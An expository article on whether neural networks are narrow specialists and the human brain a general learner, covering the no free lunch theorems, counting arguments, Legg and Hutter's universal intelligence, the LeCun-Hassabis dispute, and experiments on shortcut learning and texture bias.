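# Specialisation and generality in neural networks and the human brain

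## The argument that neural networks are narrow and the brain is general

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples. To tell cats from dogs, for instance, it adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers are mostly right, rather than following rules that someone has written out. Deep networks, which have many layers, became the leading technique in artificial intelligence after 2012, when one of them far outdid its rivals at labelling photographs. As deep networks succeeded at more tasks, several psychologists and computer scientists objected that each network was narrow. They argued that it did only the job it was trained for, often by tricks that failed when conditions changed, whereas a human brain can learn almost anything. A person who can name the animals in a photograph can also learn chess, but on this view a network that names them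 cannot do so unless engineers redesign it.

The objection combines claims about different parts of a network, and some of them can be true while others are false. Separating them requires a basic understanding of those parts.

### How a neural network works

Take an image classifier, a network that receives a photograph and returns a label. The photograph enters as a long list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. These numbers pass through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function:

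output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is often the function that turns negative sums into zero. The output goes to the next layer. The last layer has one unit for each possible label, and the label with the highest number is the network's answer. The weights (including the constants) hold everything the network has learned.

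A network's architecture is its layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform, and ordinary training does not change it. Many image classifiers have a convolutional architecture, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture, so that a circle in the top left corner produces the same response as a circle in the bottom right. This is an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading systems now use a different architecture, the transformer. Its central operation, attention, gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the task, such as the key words in a sentence.

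Whatever the architecture, the weights usually start random, and the network has no function until training gives it one. Training needs an objective, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a great many examples. AlexNet, the classifier that set off the boom in 2012, had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories, as the psychologist Gary Marcus reports in *Deep Learning* (2018). The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

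Researchers normally test a network on examples that they held back from training. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorise, but only for examples of the same kind. A harder test changes the conditions, such as by using a new camera angle or an odd background. Marcus describes a case from 1997 in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the rule "copy the other digits and write 0" fits the training examples as well as the rule "copy everything". A rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut. Those networks had only three layers, and experiments are needed to show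 how far large modern networks share the fault.

Four more terms recur in the debate:

- Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which developers feed a network an enormous and varied body of data, billions or trillions of examples, to give it a broad base. It takes weeks or months.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, more specific set of data, for instance radiological images. The weights start from where the earlier training left them, so the network can reuse what it has learned.
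- Reinforcement learning replaces correct answers with rewards. The network tries something, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may be a person's rating, a game score or a check that a sum is right; in self-play, a program earns it by beating copies of itself.
- A language model is a network that learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further, by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and to reason in steps before it answers.

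### Four claims and where they came from

Stated separately, the argument comes to this:

1. A trained network does one thing.
2. It does that thing by shortcuts.
3. The brain can learn almost anything.
4. So a new task, such as chess, needs a new architecture.

This inference is weak. Even if a trained network does only one thing, and does it by shortcuts, an engineer could still reset the weights and train the same layout on something else. The claim that the layout itself must be abandoned needs further support, and the researchers who developed the argument between 2016 and 2018 did offer some.

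*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) made the fullest case for this argument. Its main example was the DQN, a DeepMind network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The DQN reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games, but it learned each game from scratch, and slowly. On Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes, it trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within 15 to 20 minutes.

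That last comparison was informal, with only two players and one game, and Frostbite was a game on which the DQN did particularly badly. Later versions of the network reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but still needed far more play than a person does. A stronger part of the argument is that the DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal, while a person who can play Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a little, or touch every ice floe exactly once.

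Reviewers objected that the comparison was between a network starting from scratch and an adult with years of experience of objects, goals and other games. Lake and colleagues accepted this description, but replied that people never start from scratch and that a machine meant to learn like a person must also bring knowledge to new tasks. They doubted that ordinary training could supply that knowledge in a fixed architecture, however much data it used. They thought researchers might have to explore basic changes in the architecture or build in some of what infants start with, such as a grasp of physical objects and of other people's aims. Their doubt about training is one real reason for the claim about redesign. They also mentioned, with some sympathy, the hope that bigger datasets, richer tasks and more computing power might be enough, but were not sure it was realistic.

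In his survey, Marcus pressed the point about shortcuts, arguing that deep learning works well when data are plentiful and the test closely resembles the training set, but breaks down as the two diverge. He would not call a system general if it learned many games separately and carried nothing over from one to the next, because the aim is knowledge that accumulates and transfers. (Transfer is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another.) He proposed combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods of manipulating symbols.

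The vision researchers Yuille and Liu (2018) made the claim about architecture most plainly in *Deep Nets*. They wrote that most deep networks "are designed for single tasks", and that one designed to classify ImageNet photographs cannot find the joints of a human body. They contrasted the "growing zoo" of architectures for particular visual tasks with human vision, which performs all of them. They noted exceptions, including a single network that performed several visual tasks. A year earlier, the computer scientist Darwiche (2017) argued in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* that neural networks fit functions to data, and that the abilities they had so far reproduced in this way, such as recognising objects and speech, barely rose to the level of many animals.

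All of this describes the systems of the mid-2010s, and much of it is now out of date. Developers made networks larger and trained them on far more varied data, an approach that Lake and colleagues had doubted. The leading systems of 2026 summarise documents, write computer code and solve mathematical problems with one set of weights. Marcus's example of a question that no training set could answer was how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, but people now ask language models such questions every day. The claim that a trained network does one thing is therefore false of the best-known networks, though it is still true of many others. The remaining claims are harder to assess, because a network that does many things may still rely on shortcuts and learn less flexibly than a person.

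### What it would take to turn an image classifier into a chess player

Suppose that someone has a classifier trained on ImageNet and wants it to play chess. At least four things might have to change.

The most visible is the interface, the form in which inputs reach the network and its outputs are read. Given a photograph of a chess position, the classifier would return the best-fitting of its thousand labels rather than a move. So an engineer has to choose how to write positions as numbers and a list of possible moves for the output. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the input to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, as a stack of 8 × 8 grids with one number for each square. Each of the last eight positions takes 14 grids, twelve for the places of the six kinds of piece on either side and two for repetitions of the position. Seven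 more grids record whose turn it is, castling rights and move counts, for a total of 14 × 8 + 7 = 119. Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020) gives an output encoding of 8 × 8 × 73, or 4,672 possible moves.

People make these choices and could make them differently. A related chess network in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) started with an input of 39 grids, and better input features improved its play more than switching to a transformer did. An interface can also be general. Chess players have long written their moves as text, so a language model can receive a position and return a move without any new encoding.

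The weights would have to change almost completely. The classifier's weights respond to edges, textures and the shapes of animals, and don't encode how a knight moves. Old weights are sometimes a useful starting point for a new task. Yuille and Liu recount that networks at first failed on PASCAL, an image dataset for locating objects that was nearly a hundred times smaller than ImageNet, but succeeded once researchers started from weights trained on ImageNet. But both datasets consist of photographs, which have much less in common with chess positions than with each other.

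The learning method could stay the same. The classifier learned from correctly labelled photographs, and a chess network can learn from positions labelled with the move that a strong player chose. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor for the board game Go, began this way, training on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts before it played against itself. An engineer might prefer self-play from the start, because a network that learns by imitation depends on the quality of its examples. That would change the learning method but not the network's layers.

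The architecture needs the least work in this example, although the argument treats it as the obstacle. Convolutional filters can run over a chessboard's grid of squares much as they run over an image's grid of pixels. *Chess AI* (2021) describes the body of AlphaZero's network as 19 residual blocks, which are groups of convolutional layers with extra connections that skip past them. Researchers had already used this design to classify ImageNet photographs. Only the ends of the network are made for the game, with one output for the choice of move and another for the likely result. An engineer could keep the body of the classifier, fit new ends and train it from scratch.

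A defender of the original argument has two good replies. One is that a network is only part of a strong game program. Darwiche objected to people who called AlphaGo a neural network, since it also relied on decades-old techniques for searching through possible continuations. Someone has to add that search machinery to the image classifier. The other reply is that a network needs its engineers to adapt it. Lake and colleagues granted that AlphaGo's makers could reprogram and retrain it for many variants of Go, such as boards of odd shapes or rules that reverse the aim, but they objected that a good human player adapts without such help. This is a fair point against the systems of that time, but it concerns the system together with its engineers and does not show that chess needs a new architecture.

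### Which evidence bears on which claim

Official definitions of general AI blur the same distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research aims from a meeting of more than 100 participants, covers systems that already perform many different tasks or could do so after adaptation, and treats self-driving cars as narrow. A system's current weights determine which tasks it already performs, but its adaptability also depends on further training, and so on the learning method and the architecture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to a variety of tasks, though all the examples it gives concern molecules. The image classifier might also count as general-purpose under such a loose standard.

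Evidence about a trained network does not always apply to its architecture. A classifier that fails on an unusual camera angle has a fault in its weights, but the same architecture might do better with different training.

| Claim | What it is mainly about | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network does one thing | The weights | Single networks trained on many tasks; specialist and general systems compared in use |
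| It does that thing by shortcuts | The weights, and the inductive biases that shaped them | Tests on changed data |
| The brain can learn almost anything | A person's inborn equipment, way of learning and past experience, all at once | Mathematical limits on learners; studies of the brain and of human skill transfer; people and machines on unfamiliar tasks |
| A new task such as chess needs a new architecture | The architecture, which is easily confused with the interface | What engineers changed to get from one game to another; chess played by language models |

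The claim that the brain is general is the hardest to test. Nobody can erase an adult's memory and watch the same brain learn chess without prior experience, so any comparison between a person and a network involves learners with different histories. Critics of deep learning mostly took the claim for granted. Some researchers reject it and argue that humans are specialists too, adapted by evolution to a small fraction of all possible tasks.

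## Mathematical arguments about whether any learner can be general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over whether humans are specialists. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only think they are general. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are "extremely general", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Both men appealed to mathematics. LeCun based his case partly on the number of possible functions. Hassabis argued from the theory of computation, but granted that the no free lunch theorem forces every practical system to specialise to some degree.

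### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert published a "no free lunch" theorem for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search in 1997. In the learning version, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on inputs they did not see in training. On yes/no problems, that average is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Researchers have often cited the theorem as proof that every problem needs a learner designed for it.

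A small example shows why. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. A problem assigns yes or no to each string, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible problems. Two learners see the same five answers: no for 000, 001 and 010, and yes for 100 and 101. Learner A adopts the rule "yes if the first digit is 1", which fits all five, and so predicts no for 011 and yes for 110 and 111. Learner B also remembers the five answers but predicts the opposite of A on the three unseen inputs. Eight of the 256 problems agree with the five answers, and they differ from one another only on those three inputs.

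| Correct answers for 011, 110 and 111 | Learner A gets right | Learner B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 3 | 0 |
| yes, no, no | 0 | 3 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Any two learners would tie. For any unseen input, the correct answer is yes in four of the eight problems and no in the other four, so any prediction is right in exactly half of them. The same holds for each of the 32 possible sets of answers to the five seen inputs, and therefore for all 256 problems together. When every problem is equally likely, the answers a learner has seen give it no information about the rest.

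*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the theorems to cross-validation, which scientists usually use to choose between learning methods. They hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that does best on the part they held back. Wolpert imagines another scientist who instead keeps the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does just as well. Anyone who trusts a method's track record must therefore be assuming something about the world. According to Wolpert, nobody has yet formalised that assumption.

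The version for search has a similar consequence. A search method looks for the best value of some quantity by testing one point after another. When the goal is to find a low point, a method that always moves uphill beats one that always moves downhill on some problems and loses on others. Weighted by size, these wins and losses balance out across all problems.

None of this depends on the world really being so disorderly. In simplified form, Wolpert's general formula is

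average performance of a learner = Σ P(f) × (its performance on f)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, and P(f) is the probability that the world presents that problem. A learner does well if its strengths lie where P(f) is high. No free lunch is the special case in which every P(f) is equal, and Wolpert uses that case as a tool for proofs, not as a description of the world. For search, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that if someone takes any problem in the set and shuffles its values among its inputs, the result is also in the set. Judging chess positions is nothing like this. Shuffling the values would make a position with an extra queen no more likely to be winning than one without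 it. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

Wolpert warns that although an uneven world favours some learners, knowing that it is uneven is not enough to identify them. People who dismiss the theorem tend to overlook this. Suppose that, in the small case above, the rule "yes if the first digit is 1" holds half the time and the other seven problems share the remaining half equally. Learner A then averages 71% on the unseen inputs and Learner B 29%. If the problem with the answers yes, no, no occurs half the time instead, the two averages swap. Justifying a learner therefore requires evidence that its preferences match the problems it will meet.

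### Counting the functions a brain could realise

LeCun's counting argument concerns which functions a system can represent, regardless of the examples it has seen. A yes/no function of n bits gives one of two answers to each of 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. There are 256 functions for three bits and 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits, for ten bits.

Suppose b bits completely describe a system, whether a brain or a computer, including everything it has learned. Those bits can form only 2^b patterns, so the system can compute at most 2^b functions, whatever happens to it. It would need at least 2ⁿ bits to be able to compute every function of n bits.

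LeCun applied this to human vision in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, and called it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". The optic nerve has about one million fibres, so he treated the input to the visual cortex as one million bits. The number of yes/no functions of that input is 2^(2^1,000,000), whose exponent alone has 301,030 digits. If the brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, then b is 3.2 × 10¹⁵, and the brain can realise at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) functions. This is effectively zero as a share of the total, and would still be if the brain were a billion times larger.

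The same conclusion holds for much smaller inputs. A grid of 8 × 8 squares, each black or white, holds 64 bits. A system able to compute every yes/no function of such a grid would need 2⁶⁴ bits, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is nearly 6,000 times as many as the imagined brain has. That brain could cover every function only for inputs of up to 51 bits. AlexNet, with 60 million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, could cover every function only for inputs of up to 30 bits.

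The arithmetic is correct, but it reveals little about humans in particular because it applies to every finite system. By its measure, a brain and an image classifier from 2012 differ by only 21 bits of input. It also counts all functions equally, although nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern. For a 64-bit grid, the only way to state a typical function is to write out all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ answers. A person loses nothing of value by being unable to learn such a list. Counting cannot show whether the tiny share of functions that a brain can realise includes the ones worth learning, which is what matters.

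### Giving simple problems more weight

If "general" means good at every function, with all functions counted equally, nothing is general. A usable definition has to count some problems more than others. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

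Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. It may be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
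- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
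- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and an agent that chooses this way will do well in the environments that carry most of the weight.

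The formula gives very low scores to narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that records how much reward has followed each action and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, has the highest score. It weighs every possible environment by its simplicity and its fit with experience, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

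Bruce Edmonds, a critic of the proposal, argued that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply because it needs a uniform average over problems, and their weights are not uniform. They are right on this point because, as in the three-digit case, learners no longer all perform equally well on average when some problems get extra weight.

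It is harder to say whether the weights are right. The shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. No one can calculate K exactly either, so the formula defines intelligence but does not provide a test for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Wolpert makes a milder objection to work that uses program length to refute his theorem, including a later paper that Hutter co-wrote. In his view, such work assumes a world that favours short programs, so its finding that some learners do better in that world is unsurprising.

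Legg and Hutter did not assume that people would score well on their scale. They wrote that much of the human brain is set up to process information from the human senses and "thus is quite specialised", and that some learning algorithms might match it. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had therefore taken a position close to LeCun's 18 years before his colleague Hassabis attacked it.

### Whether real problems share enough structure

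One learner can do well on many real problems if real problems tend to be simple and ordinary networks are biased towards simple solutions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence of both conditions.

Goldblum and colleagues measured the simplicity of real data by compressing it. Random data hardly compresses at all. Of all binary strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. To test whether real labels are different, the researchers trained a network to predict the labels in a dataset, shrank the network, and added up the bits needed to store it together with the corrections that recover every label exactly. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two well-known collections of small images, the total was much smaller than a plain list of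 the labels. Real labels therefore contain a great deal of pattern, which random labels almost never do.

They also proved a no free lunch theorem of their own, which explains why compression matters. Suppose that someone assigns labels from C categories at random to n examples. With high probability, every classifier p then satisfies

error(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + smaller terms)

The error is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, and ln C is the error from pure guessing. K(p) is the length of the shortest description of the classifier. As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, so a classifier much smaller than its dataset cannot fit random labels noticeably better than by guessing. If a fairly small network fits a large dataset well, the labels cannot plausibly be random.

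Goldblum and colleagues tested the preferences of neural networks using GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They generated number sequences from short arithmetical formulas and measured the probability that the model assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. The training text might contribute to this preference, but part of it comes from the architecture itself, because copies of an earlier model, GPT-2, also tended to produce repetitive sequences when their weights were still random.

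Another of their experiments bears on the claim that a new task needs a new architecture. They took tables of data on, for example, flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on these pictures. Tables have none of the spatial structure that convolution exploits, but the networks still predicted the labels well. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what the networks had learned accounted for most of their accuracy.

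The choice between architectures need not depend on human judgement either. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if a program picked the best of 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's accuracy on new examples would, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. They also combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on ImageNet. With a mild penalty for relying on the large network, the combination did well on both. Wolpert's objection to cross-validation still applies in principle, since the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source, not unseen inputs in an arbitrary world. The objection has little force in practice because the causes of flight delays, for example, are much the same for new flights as for past ones.

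Goldblum and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the no free lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which inductive biases a model needs. The theorems make clear that a learner's success always depends on a match between its inductive biases and the world, and the experiments are valuable because they show that such a match exists. But the theorems don't support the belief that each new task needs its own architecture, because that would follow only if the tasks had no structure in common.

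The match has limits. An image network that can handle a table of flight delays may still need more data than a method built for tables, or perform worse in the end. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a standard transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out some simple step-by-step procedures, and that it often learns shortcuts on such problems instead. Models that reason in steps can spend more computation on harder questions, though not without limit. A preference for simple rules also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right one. Marcus's small networks, trained only on even numbers, learned to write 0 as the last digit, a rule no more complicated than copying the digit.

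### The dispute over human generality

LeCun's main example on the podcast was chess. He said humans are terrible at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore a large tree of possible moves. He added that computers have for decades handled tasks that people regard as the height of intellect, such as calculus, while robots still cannot do what any cat can. He concluded that human intelligence is highly specialised and that "general intelligence" is a misleading name for it.

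Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines in this sense. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that, with the right program, can carry out any computation that any known computer can. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

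Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He accepted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could carry out any computation given unlimited resources. But he said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small share of all functions.

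The longest statement of his side is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two things that people mean when they call humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as walking, planning and recognising objects. They reply that these are the skills humans needed to survive, and that they look like a complete set only to the species that has them. The second is that a person can specialise in any given task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They reply with the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, who they argue is not good at chess compared with the best computers. Since writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult,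 they conclude that chess itself cannot be very hard, and that people admire his play only because other humans are so much worse.

Carlsen's defeat by machines shows that a human brain cannot search as many positions as a computer, which limits how well people can play chess. It does not show that evolution limited the range of tasks people can learn to survival skills. Chess was of no use to hunter-gatherers, yet people learn it, and for decades after the first chess programs the best human players were still stronger than any machine. If being good at a task means matching the best possible machine, nearly every chess program is bad at chess too, including Deep Blue, which was built only to play it.

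Hassabis's point about the invention of chess is not conclusive either, because people invent games that people can play. Games that human minds could never learn would not have become popular, so the list of human inventions would look just as impressive whether or not such games exist. Science is better evidence, since people discovered quantum mechanics rather than designing it to suit their brains. But science also relies on writing, instruments and the work of many generations, so it shows what people can achieve together over centuries rather than what one brain can learn.

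His appeal to Turing machines is weaker still, because being able to compute something doesn't mean being able to learn it. Someone with paper, a pencil and a chess engine's code could in principle work out the engine's moves by hand. At one step a second, without sleep, a billion steps would take almost 32 years, while a modern processor does that many in about a second. The person would only be following instructions, and might understand chess no better at the end. A desktop computer approximates a Turing machine at least as well as a brain does, but it learns nothing until someone gives it a learning program.

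Hassabis did say that a general learner needs enough data. But with unlimited data and memory, learning becomes trivial, since the learner can store the answer to every input. At one example a second, a person could see every possible 31-bit input in 80 years, but seeing every pattern on the 64-bit grid of black and white squares would take more than 500 billion years. To learn such a task in a lifetime, a learner must be able to guess most answers correctly from a few examples, and Turing completeness does not make its guesses more accurate.

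Goldfeder and colleagues' theoretical argument has a similar gap. They invoke the no free lunch theorem against any definition of general AI that covers everything computable, but the theorem does not apply to a definition that gives more weight to simple environments, as Legg and Hutter's does. They also argue that a system which divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That would be true if every task had to be learned separately, but when tasks share structure, learning one can also help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but warn that tasks can also compete for a network's capacity and worsen performance on each other. Experiments are needed to find out how often each occurs.

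Much of the quarrel is verbal, as LeCun said. Both sides accept that no finite system can do everything and that a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues even describe humans as able to learn a wide range of "incredible things" quickly, which is close to what most people mean by calling them general. Nor did the two men draw opposite conclusions about the AI of the day. At Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, both denied that current systems were close to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis used the words "nowhere near". (Developers have since replaced those systems with much stronger ones.)

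Researchers also disagree about how widely people and machines can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for, whereas Hassabis thinks the brain can learn far beyond it. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect a specialist AI to beat one that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks, and would not use the same AI for protein folding and laundry folding. They therefore want researchers to judge a system by how fast it learns useful new tasks. Hassabis puts large AI models in the same class as the brain, as general learners whose architecture does not tie them to any one task. No theorem settles the disagreement, because each view depends on how much the tasks people care about have in common.

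## Experiments on how networks take shortcuts

Marcus's networks that could copy only even numbers were very small. Researchers have since looked for the same fault in much larger networks and asked what causes it and what removes it.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that fits the training examples and works on new examples of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. A rule that fits the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind amounts to memorising.

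They illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between corner and shape. Several rules would have fitted the training pictures:

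| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same corners | Other corners | Other sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means a star | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by the corner | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels (stars are larger) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by the shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

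Nothing in the training pictures favours the last rule over the two above it, so the network had no way to infer that people regard shape as the point of the exercise. The table also shows why one altered test is not enough to rule out shortcuts, since moving the shapes would not expose a network that counts pixels.

A network that takes a shortcut may still generalise widely, but in ways nobody intended. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and confidently classify abstract patterns as guitars.

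### Why training favours shortcuts

Training gives more weight to any feature that helps lower the network's error, whether or not a person would think it relevant. Simple, strong or frequent features lower the error fastest, so the network learns them first. Training then computes further adjustments, together called the gradient, whose size depends on how much error remains. Once the first features have brought the error close to zero, the network receives almost no signal to learn the others, an effect that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation.

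A small invented example shows the effect in numbers. Suppose that a network with a single unit must decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and that two features separate the training scans perfectly. One is a metal mark that appears only on scans of sick patients, because they all came from one hospital. The other is a cloudy patch in the lung. The mark is sharp and has a strength of 3, while the patch is faint and has a strength of 1. (For healthy patients both features have the opposite sign, so the arithmetic is the same.) If a is the weight on the mark and b the weight on the patch, then

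score for the correct answer: m = 3a + b

probability given to the correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Each training step raises each weight by the feature's strength times the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer.

| Training steps | Probability of the wrong answer | Weight on the mark | Weight on the patch | Weight on the patch if no scan has a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
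| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.52 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.41% | 1.64 | 0.55 | 2.26 |

The first step adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the weight on the mark and 0.5 to the weight on the patch. The score is then 5 and the probability of the wrong answer is below 1%, so the second step adds less than 0.01 to the weight on the patch. After ten steps, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99.6% on scans like those it trained on. On scans without a mark, that falls to 63%, even though every sick patient's scan in training had the patch. A network that never saw marks gives 91% on the same scans. If another hospital puts the mark on its healthy patients instead, the first network's probability of the correct answer falls to about 1%.

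*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a general version of this for a simplified network with two classes and two linked features. The stronger the dominant feature is, the weaker the trained network's response to the other. In an experiment with a two-layer network, the researchers shifted the training points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network then relied on the points' horizontal position and ignored their vertical position, even though both carried information. Longer training, several standard remedies and a different architecture did not help. A penalty on large outputs did, because it stopped the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature.

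The effect can help when the dominant feature remains reliable after training, because ignoring the weaker features keeps the network from fitting noise. The same preference for simplicity lets ordinary networks do well on many real problems, but it does harm when the simplest feature is an accident of the data.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and networks 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, chose the shape 22.1% of the time.

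The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same architecture on the repainted pictures. The new network chose the shape 81% of the time. The original preference therefore came largely from the photographs, in which texture was usually enough to find the right label. The new network also did better on the type of picture it had not been trained on. It had the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas the network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of repainted ones.

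Later researchers have questioned whether the test measured a preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing only the background texture changed the networks' scores.

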